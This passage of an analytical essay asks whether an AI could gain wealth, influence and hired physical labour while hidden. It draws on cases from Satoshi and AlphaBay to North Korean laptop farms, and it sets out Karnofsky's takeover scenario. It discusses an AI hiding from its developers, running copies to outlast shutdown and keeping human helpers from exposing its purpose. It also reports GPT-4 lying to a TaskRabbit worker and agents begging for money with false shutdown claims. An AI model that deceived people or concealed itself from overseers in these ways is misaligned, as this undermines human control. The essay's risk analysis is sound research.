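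Estimates of Satoshi's fortune come from Bitcoin's public transaction record. In the early days, computers competed to add each new block of transactions to the record, and the owner of the winning machine received 50 new bitcoins. Tomlin (2026), in *These Patoshi moves are probably not Satoshi*, explains how the researcher Sergio Demian Lerner identified the blocks of one early miner, who may be Satoshi. Each block contains a counter, which rose by about one per block on most machines but by 2 to 12 on this miner's. The resulting list has 21,953 blocks, which at 50 bitcoins each makes about 1.1 million bitcoins.

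Some blocks on the list probably belong to other people, because the miner's counter often restarted, and just after a restart its values overlap with those of other machines. In December 2026 someone moved coins from four addresses on the list. Tomlin thinks the coins were probably another miner's, because one block's counter stood at 113 when the early miner's should have been at about 68. Satoshi made a few early payments, but nearly all of the fortune has apparently never moved.

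Satoshi Nakamoto's bitcoin was worth about $52 billion on 7 December 2026. Hindustan Times' *Satoshi Nakamoto* (2026) had valued it at $89 billion less than six weeks earlier. Satoshi could hardly have raised such sums by selling, since anyone can watch the coins on the public record and a sale of that size would push the price down.

As far as anyone knows, Satoshi turned almost none of this money into power offline. Bitcoin itself has had far more influence, and some governments now hold it. But people were always free to run different software, and other programmers took over the work when Satoshi left.

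Journalists have repeatedly claimed to know who Satoshi is. Roberts writes in *The New York Times says it found Satoshi Nakamoto* (2026) that Newsweek wrongly named a man in California in 2014 and HBO wrongly named a Canadian programmer in 2024. In April 2026 The New York Times named the British computer scientist Adam Back, who denies being Satoshi. The newspaper had compared Satoshi's writing with 134,308 old mailing-list posts. According to Unchained's *NYT Names Adam Back as Satoshi Nakamoto*, Back was the closest match in three separate analyses and shared 67 of Satoshi's 325 hyphenation errors, nearly twice as many as the next candidate.

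Roberts objects that nearly everyone in the early Bitcoin circle shared Back's politics and interests. The security expert Bruce Schneier is undecided and writes in *Is “Satoshi Nakamoto” Really Adam Back?* (2026) that the article is convincing "but it's written to be convincing". The Chinese business site Huxiu notes that other analyses of writing style have pointed to other people. One ranked Craig Wright highly, though the High Court in London ruled in 2024 that he was not Satoshi and had forged documents on a large scale.

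The best evidence that someone is Satoshi would be a new message signed with one of Satoshi's private keys, the secret numbers that control the coins. Someone with such a key could be believed without showing a face or passport, and an AI could hold one as easily as a person can. Wright had a publicly known identity and lawyers, but he never publicly produced such a message.

### Two drug markets

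Silk Road and AlphaBay were websites where people bought drugs and other illegal goods with digital currency. Ross Ulbricht, an American in his twenties, ran Silk Road under a pseudonym from early 2011 until October 2013. Prosecutors put its drug sales at about $183 million and his commissions at about $13 million. He kept most of his money in bitcoin and lived in a rented room in San Francisco.

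According to evidence at his trial, Ulbricht paid several hundred thousand dollars in bitcoin to have people killed who had threatened the site. Investigators found no sign that anyone had died, and he had apparently paid a swindler. He had never met the supposed killers and had no reliable way to check whether the killings had happened.

Investigators found Ross Ulbricht partly through old public posts that could be tied to his real name, and agents arrested him in a public library. A judge sentenced him to life in prison in 2015, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2025 after years of campaigning by his family and libertarian supporters. The campaign had political influence, but it depended on a named prisoner whose mother could plead for him in public.

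AlphaBay was much larger than Silk Road. The US Drug Enforcement Administration's *AlphaBay, The Largest Online 'dark Market,' Shut Down* (2017) reports more than 350,000 listings near the end, about 25 times as many as Silk Road had. According to the indictment in the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Alexandre Cazes* (2017), Cazes, a Canadian who lived in Thailand, launched AlphaBay in December 2014. He and his staff took a commission on every sale, worth at least tens of millions of dollars in total. Cazes died before trial, so the charges against him were never tested in court.

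According to the indictment, AlphaBay had a security administrator, moderators, "scam watchers" and a public relations manager, all paid in digital currency, and Cazes had the final say in disputes. The site held a buyer's money until the goods arrived, took a deposit from each seller and could expel anyone, so it could make strangers keep their bargains without courts or banks. This is good evidence that someone can run a business under a pseudonym, with staff and rules, as long as everything in dispute is on a computer that he controls.

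Cazes turned more of his fortune into offline wealth than Ulbricht did. CoinDesk's *US Government Seizes Lambo and Crypto Millions from Dead Dark Web Kingpin* describes a statement putting his net worth at $23 million, including more than $8.8 million in digital currency. The rest included houses and expensive cars. In February 2017 he became a citizen of Antigua and Barbuda, which grants passports to investors. But the US District Court's *Application and Order for Publication* (2017) lists bank accounts in his own name. He needed a house and a bank to enjoy the money, and these tied it to an identifiable person, which made it possible for police to find him.

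As with Ulbricht, a personal detail from the site's early days linked the pseudonym to a real person. Thai police arrested Cazes in July 2017, about 31 months after the launch, and found evidence on an open laptop in his bedroom. He apparently killed himself in custody a week later. His sellers also depended on the physical world because they had to ship the goods. Lawfare's *Cybercrime Roundup* reports that undercover purchases revealed where several of them were.

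### An anonymous political prophet

Q, the anonymous writer behind the QAnon conspiracy theory, had a more direct influence on politics. Q began posting on a message board in October 2017, claiming to be a government official with access to top secrets, and had written nearly 5,000 messages by December 2020. Q told readers that Donald Trump was secretly fighting a ring of powerful child abusers. Several candidates for Congress repeated the theory, and some believers joined the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

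Q gained a large following without having a proven identity or a known fortune. Followers interpreted the messages for one another, so the movement needed little direction. But no government department took orders from Q, and the people who won office were publicly identified politicians who could drop Q when it suited them. Marjorie Taylor Greene, for example, won a seat in Congress in 2020 after praising Q and disowned the theory a few months later.

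Q also depended on a website that other people ran. In August 2019 companies withdrew services from Q's message board after a mass shooting, and Q posted nothing for about three months, until a successor board opened. Q stopped posting in December 2020, after Trump lost the election, apart from a brief return in 2022. That year two teams of language analysts concluded that a South African software developer had written the first messages and that a man who helped run the later message board had taken over. Both men denied it. If the analysts are right about the second man, Q could rely on the board because he helped run it.

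### Truth Terminal and its human operator

Truth Terminal is an AI account on the social network X. As Lazar (2024) explains in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)*, the researcher Andy Ayrey made it by training the open model Llama further on his own conversations with Claude. The account posted jokes, obscenities and the teachings of an invented religion. In mid-2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave it about $50,000 in bitcoin.

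An anonymous developer then created a digital token called GOAT, named after the religion (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024, *Truth Terminal*). An X user offered to send Truth Terminal some tokens, and it replied with the address of its digital wallet. It came to hold about 1.93 million GOAT, worth just over $1 million when the price reached $0.52 on 20 October 2024. The price fell sharply when someone took a spelling mistake as evidence that a human was writing the posts, so part of the token's appeal was evidently that an AI had promoted it.

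Ayrey had a large role in this. He filtered out racist posts and chose which messages the model would answer. He told Agnew in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* that he chose among several continuations of the model's text. He also managed the wallet. Many people tried to trick Truth Terminal into sending them money, but Lazar points out that this was futile because the model could act only through Ayrey. According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, Ayrey said that the model had written all the posts itself and that he would look after the wallet until a trust or similar body took over.

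Ayrey influenced the model, but he told Agnew that it had also persuaded him, by being funny and hard to forget, "to take actions on its behalf". He is a small-scale example of the human ally in Karnofsky's scenario, though he was unusually easy to persuade, since he had built the model and held 1.25 million GOAT himself.

By early 2025 admirers had donated more than 500 kinds of token to Truth Terminal, worth $43 million on paper. CryptoRank notes that nobody could readily sell them without destroying the projects behind them. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* that Ayrey did sell one holding privately. The boom ended without anyone having to make arrests or shut anything down. By late 2025 GOAT had lost more than 90% of its peak value, and Truth Terminal had acquired no known power over anything except its audience.

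### Who is missing from these cases

Famous cases don't show how often people succeed in gaining money or influence only online. They leave out operators who made a few million dollars under a false name and retired, which makes secrecy look harder to keep than it is. They also leave out the many who tried and earned nothing, which makes fortunes look easier to win. If police catch ten operators, the court records are the same whether ten others retire unnoticed or ninety do, but the share who get away is half in the first case and nine in ten in the second. In 2021 someone using the pseudonym of AlphaBay's security administrator reopened the market, so at least one senior member may have escaped the raid.

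Authorities also make an unusual effort to catch criminals. Those from six other countries helped the United States close AlphaBay. Someone who breaks no laws might stay anonymous longer, as Satoshi has, but lawful business also leaves records. The founders of Bored Ape Yacht Club, a series of digital pictures that sold for large sums, used pseudonyms in public until BuzzFeed News identified two of them in 2022, partly from company records.

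Most people who get rich online do so openly. The founder of a web shop registers a company, borrows from a bank and can sue a supplier who cheats. Investors, banks and courts will do far more for someone they can identify, so most people who stay anonymous have a strong reason to. The careers of anonymous operators therefore understate what an online business can achieve with legal standing. An AI working for a named owner would be in a similar position to the web shop's founder, while an AI hiding from its developers would be closer to Cazes. North Korean IT workers who hold remote jobs under false names are a mixed case, because a state supports them.

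### Holding office, and staying switched on

Satoshi and Cazes gained wealth online, and Q and Truth Terminal gained attention, but none of them took control of an existing institution. AlphaBay's staff obeyed Cazes because he had built the site and controlled their pay. An established company or ministry has to know who its directors or ministers are, because courts, auditors and voters hold those people responsible.

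Instead of holding a post, an anonymous actor could advise or pay the person who does. If that worked, outsiders would see only an ordinary official, and the case would not appear on any list of anonymous careers. The known cases are therefore better evidence that anonymous people seldom hold office than that they seldom influence officials.

Some of what exposed these people, such as a bedroom police could search or a Lamborghini, would matter less for an AI. Cazes's arrest ended his career, but if copies of an AI were running in several places, shutting one down would not stop the others. An AI still needs chips that run day and night, an account to pay for them and, in most cases today, an operator, who can change or stop it.

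*AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes AI agents that begged people for $20, saying they would be shut down without it and sometimes pretending to be children. The pleas may have been false, but somebody has to pay for the computing. A few copies of a model might run unnoticed on rented machines, but the hundreds of millions of copies in Karnofsky's scenario would fill data centres, whose owners and electricity suppliers would want to know who their customer was.

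## Directing physical work from a distance

An AI with money could pay people to do what it can't do without a body. Karnofsky's argument relies on human allies to do this work, and a hired person can supply local knowledge as well as labour. Company directors already run mines and building sites they seldom visit. They know much less about each site than the people working there, and an AI would have the same difficulty.

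### What a distant manager can't see

Economists call this the principal–agent problem. The principal is whoever wants the work done, and the "agent", in this older sense of the word, is the worker. The worker knows how hard he tried, what he found when he opened the wall and which step he skipped, while the manager knows only what he reports and what she can check.

Remote management works well when software can record the results. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues ran an experiment at the Chinese travel company Ctrip in which call-centre staff worked from home four days a week, and their performance rose by 13%. The company could count every call, but a building site has no equivalent measure. Even at Ctrip, home workers were less likely to be promoted than equally productive office staff, perhaps because managers noticed them less.

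One remedy is to pay only for proven results. Suppose a job pays *w*, doing it properly costs the worker *c* in time and expenses, and the manager catches a faked result with probability *q*. A worker who cares only about money earns *w* − *c* by doing the job and (1 − *q*)*w* on average by faking it. He therefore does the job if

*q* > *c*/*w*.

If a job pays $25 and doing it costs the worker $15, the manager has to catch at least 60% of fakes to remove the incentive to cheat. If getting caught would also lose the worker future jobs worth $75 to him, the threshold falls to 15 / (25 + 75), or 15%. Regular workers therefore need less checking than strangers. Most people are more honest than this imaginary worker, so these thresholds are higher than a manager would usually need.

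Paying for results works poorly when faults take years to appear, as with a bad weld. A manager can instead employ a local supervisor who watches the work and knows the place. The manager then has to trust the supervisor, who might share the proceeds of bad work with the crew, but one supervisor is easier to monitor than fifty workers.

Customers also rely on licences, guarantees and reputations. A homeowner can hire an electrician without understanding wiring, and the council in Rochelle didn't need to know how to pull a pump out of a well. An AI could hire people with tacit skill and local knowledge in the same way, as long as somebody could sign the contract.

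An AI could do some things better than a human head office, such as reading every message from a thousand workers and comparing every photograph with the plans. But it would still depend on what workers and cameras sent, and software can now fake a convincing photograph. The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says that sites where agents hire people need to authenticate workers' evidence without invasive surveillance.

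### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

In 2023 many people read that GPT-4 had hired a human and lied to him. *The TaskRabbit example*, an account by the evaluators at ARC Evals (later renamed METR), shows how much people steered the model.

The evaluators told GPT-4 in its prompt to hire someone to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep software out). They gave the model a false name, a debit card with $250, and an account on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. They had not yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher typed and clicked for the model and described each page to it in text.

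GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20 and chose a worker, who opened the account within about a quarter of an hour. When the login page showed another CAPTCHA, the model planned to pass it to a second copy of itself. The researcher removed this plan and added a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The worker solved one and then asked whether he was dealing with a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. He solved a second CAPTCHA, but it had expired by the time the model returned to the login page. The researcher ended the test there, so the model never got into the account.

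The episode shows that a stranger may work for an unseen client, and keep working after becoming suspicious. It is poor evidence that GPT-4 could have arranged the work alone, though current agents can use a browser themselves. All the work took place on a screen, so the model could easily check it.

### Sites where agents hire people

RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise jobs, choose workers and pay them. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* lists typical jobs, such as collecting packages, taking photographs and attending meetings. In December RentAHuman showed more than 787,000 worker profiles but not how many jobs had been completed.

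The available counts suggest that few people were hired. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found 303 advertisements on 20 February, offering 12,049 places, since one advertisement can ask for hundreds of people. Its breakdown implies that about 295 places, or 2.4%, had been filled, although 50,953 applications had come in. Only 37 advertisements were marked "completed", and 35 of those showed no filled place, because whoever posts a job can close it without hiring anyone. One of the researchers applied for a job, followed an Instagram page as required and sent a screenshot, but nobody accepted the application or paid.

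Most of the clients were probably people. Mehta and Deshkumar traced 99 of the 303 advertisements to software channels, which people can also use. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 981 listings from 31 May and found 779 real tasks after excluding promotions and the like. The site labelled the client as a human in 676 of these tasks and as an agent or bot in 72. These labels are unreliable, since in February all 99 advertisements from software channels had a "human" label or another label that didn't identify an agent.

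Of the 779 tasks, 48.5% involved doing something in the physical world. Clients asked for photographs in 37.1%, for proof of the worker's identity in 30.9%, and for repeated checks in 19.4%. Clients labelled as agents asked for photographs and repeated checks more often than human clients. Agents may do so because they can't go and look themselves. But their 72 listings came from only 20 names, and the difference in repeated checks reversed when YeckehZaare removed one name.

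The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes the experience of Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter who offered to work for AI agents for $5 an hour. No agent contacted him. When he applied for jobs himself, an agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic. He hesitated, and it sent ten messages in 24 hours. After two days, he had earned nothing.

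Among rival sites, YeckehZaare found one listing on Human Pages and none on GoHireHumans. RentAHuman has attracted far more people looking for work than jobs. In July, JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) had already reported more than 776,000 sign-ups. According to the company's own description in Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, the company has also used its site for larger projects, such as collecting data for robotics companies and running a laundromat with an AI manager.

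Low demand on one new site is weak evidence of how many people an AI could hire. An agent with a bank card can use a courier or an ordinary freelance site, where it looks like any other customer. Luna, Andon Labs' store agent, has already hired shop staff. Legal standing is a bigger obstacle, because a worker the agent doesn't pay has to find a person or company behind it to sue.

### North Korean workers and their American hosts

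North Korea has for years sent IT workers abroad to take remote jobs at American companies under false or stolen identities. They can do the work from China or Russia. Employers mail laptops to American addresses and expect the employees to be there, so the workers pay Americans to keep the laptops in their homes. The US government says the scheme brings in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

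| Hosts | Employers | Income from the scheme | Hosts' payment | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | 309 | $17.1 million | $176,850 | 102 months |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | Over 100 | Over $5 million | Nearly $700,000, shared with four others | 108 and 92 months |
| Erick Prince | Over 64 | Over $943,000 | $89,000 | 18 months |
| Matthew Knoot | At least 4 | Over $250,000 | $15,100 | 18 months |

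The figures for Chapman come from SecurityWeek, Fortune (2025) and the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). Those for the Wangs come from the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, and those for Prince and Knoot come from its *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*. Hosts received between about 1% and 14% of the income, so a plausible American presence cost little. The workers supplied the skill themselves and needed almost no local knowledge from the hosts.

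The scheme still relied on supervisors. Kejia Wang managed at least five hosts, who together kept hundreds of companies' computers in their homes, and he travelled to China twice to meet people involved. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) describes a North Korean official in Russia whose job was to monitor the IT workers there and make sure they met their earnings targets. North Korea can punish these workers at home, but it evidently still thought someone should watch them in person. An AI would have no such power to punish its helpers unless a state gave it that power.

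The Wangs also set up shell companies, including Hopana Tech and Independent Lab, to make the workers look like employees of real American businesses. These companies had no staff and did no work, but their bank accounts received millions of dollars from employers, much of which the Wangs and their partners sent abroad. A registered name and a bank account were enough to get many businesses to pay. The companies were useless once investigators looked at them, and the FBI seized their websites in October 2024.

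The hosts took most of the risk. Prince and Knoot were the seventh and eighth to be sentenced in five months, while eight others charged with the Wangs were still free in April 2026. Helpers abroad can go to prison too. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who sold stolen identities to the workers, was sentenced to 60 months in prison and agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*.

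The scheme is harder to catch than these cases suggest. They account for about $23 million over several years, a small part of the total income. In September 2026, federal agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices, as Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*. Otto (2026) reports in *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* that 14 people were charged. iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* reports that researchers expected the disruption to be short-lived.

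An AI acting for itself would need much the same help to hold such jobs, and the North Korean workers show that a distant actor can get that help for years. They also gained more than wages, since one of the Wangs' partners abroad copied controlled technical data from a California defence contractor over about ten weeks in 2024. But none of these cases gave North Korea control of a company that had hired its workers.

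### Saboteurs recruited online

Since 2022, people working for Russia have used messaging apps to recruit saboteurs in Europe, often young people with no training. Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, counted 12 Russian attacks in Europe in 2023 and 34 in 2024, not all of them by recruits found online.

In March 2024 a group organised by Dylan Earl, a young British drug dealer, set fire to a warehouse in east London that held goods for Ukraine. Earl's contact in the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, complained that Earl had acted without approval and said this made it impossible to pay him. The contact had found someone willing to commit arson but could not control when he did it. A court sentenced Earl to 17 years in prison.

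Other recruits achieved less. Polish police broke up a spy ring that had prepared to derail trains carrying aid to Ukraine before it could do so, and in December 2023 a court convicted 14 foreigners of working for it. But in May 2024 a fire destroyed a Warsaw shopping centre with about 1,400 shops and stalls, and the Polish government later concluded that Russia had ordered the fire.

The known cases don't give a reliable failure or arrest rate. Cases often become known through an arrest, while investigators may blame a successful fire on faulty wiring. Recruits who take an advance and disappear don't usually report it to the police.

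Sabotage also avoids much of the principal–agent problem, because a distant client can learn from the news that a building has burned down and doesn't need to check the quality of the work. Someone who wants a factory built has to check thousands of details that the news doesn't cover. Cases of recruited sabotage are therefore better evidence that an online actor could cause disruption than that it could build anything.

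### How many helpers can keep a secret

If each of *n* helpers exposes a project with probability *p*, and the helpers are independent of one another, the project stays hidden with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Helpers | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 60% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.6% |
| 500 | 61% | 0.7% | Almost zero |

With *p* at 1%, a project with 69 helpers has about an even chance of being exposed. If 1% is each helper's risk per year, a project with 100 helpers has only about a 5% chance of lasting three years without exposure.

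Nobody knows the value of *p* for people hired by an AI. The physicist David Robert Grimes estimated in 2016, from three American scandals that became public, that each person involved had about a 4-in-a-million chance per year of exposing the secret. At that rate, even 100,000 people would keep a secret for a year about two-thirds of the time. But he counted whole organisations, including many people who probably knew nothing, and those who did know often had careers to protect and official secrecy rules to follow. Strangers doing odd jobs for an unknown client have less reason to be loyal, although they also know less about the secret.

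Independence is a strong assumption, since one bank inquiry may expose every helper who shares a paymaster. For a given *p*, such links make it more likely that nobody is exposed, but they also mean that one discovery can end the whole project. In the extreme case, where either all 500 helpers are exposed or none are, the project stays hidden 99% of the time when *p* is 1%. Separate groups have the opposite effect. If the 500 helpers worked in ten groups of 50 that didn't know about each other, at least one group would almost certainly be exposed, but on average about six of the ten would not be.

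An open, lawful business doesn't face this calculation, because it doesn't need to hide. It can advertise for 500 workers, put its name on the gate and call the police if someone steals from it.

### Errands, firms and industries

An AI can already get people to run errands. Taking a photograph or making a delivery requires one or two people, is easy to check and does little harm if it goes wrong. Someone on the spot can also find out whether a shop is open or a machine is running, so the AI can learn many of the local facts it can't get from text.

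Running a firm of several hundred people takes managers who know the place and stay long enough to earn trust. An AI could hire them through a company with a human owner, and they would bring much of the tacit and local knowledge it lacked, but they would also gain power over the AI. A site manager who alone knows which suppliers are reliable can ask for more money, or refuse an order and keep the staff's loyalty. Human owners accept the same risk, but they can visit the site and go to court in their own names.

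An actor can still hire people to do work on the scale of an industry, but so many are needed that hiding it from other powerful organisations is practically impossible. A chipmaker such as TSMC needs thousands of skilled staff and hundreds of suppliers, and a large data centre may need energy permits. A company operating openly could direct such work, as long as governments, lenders and staff let it continue.

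Such a company could still hide its purpose. If 10,000 people worked there openly and only five knew what the AI ultimately wanted, the calculation would apply only to those five. With *p* at 1%, the secret would survive about 95% of the time. But regulators and employees could infer the purpose from what the company built and bought. The AI would then need them to accept an innocent explanation, or to discover the real purpose too late to stop it.
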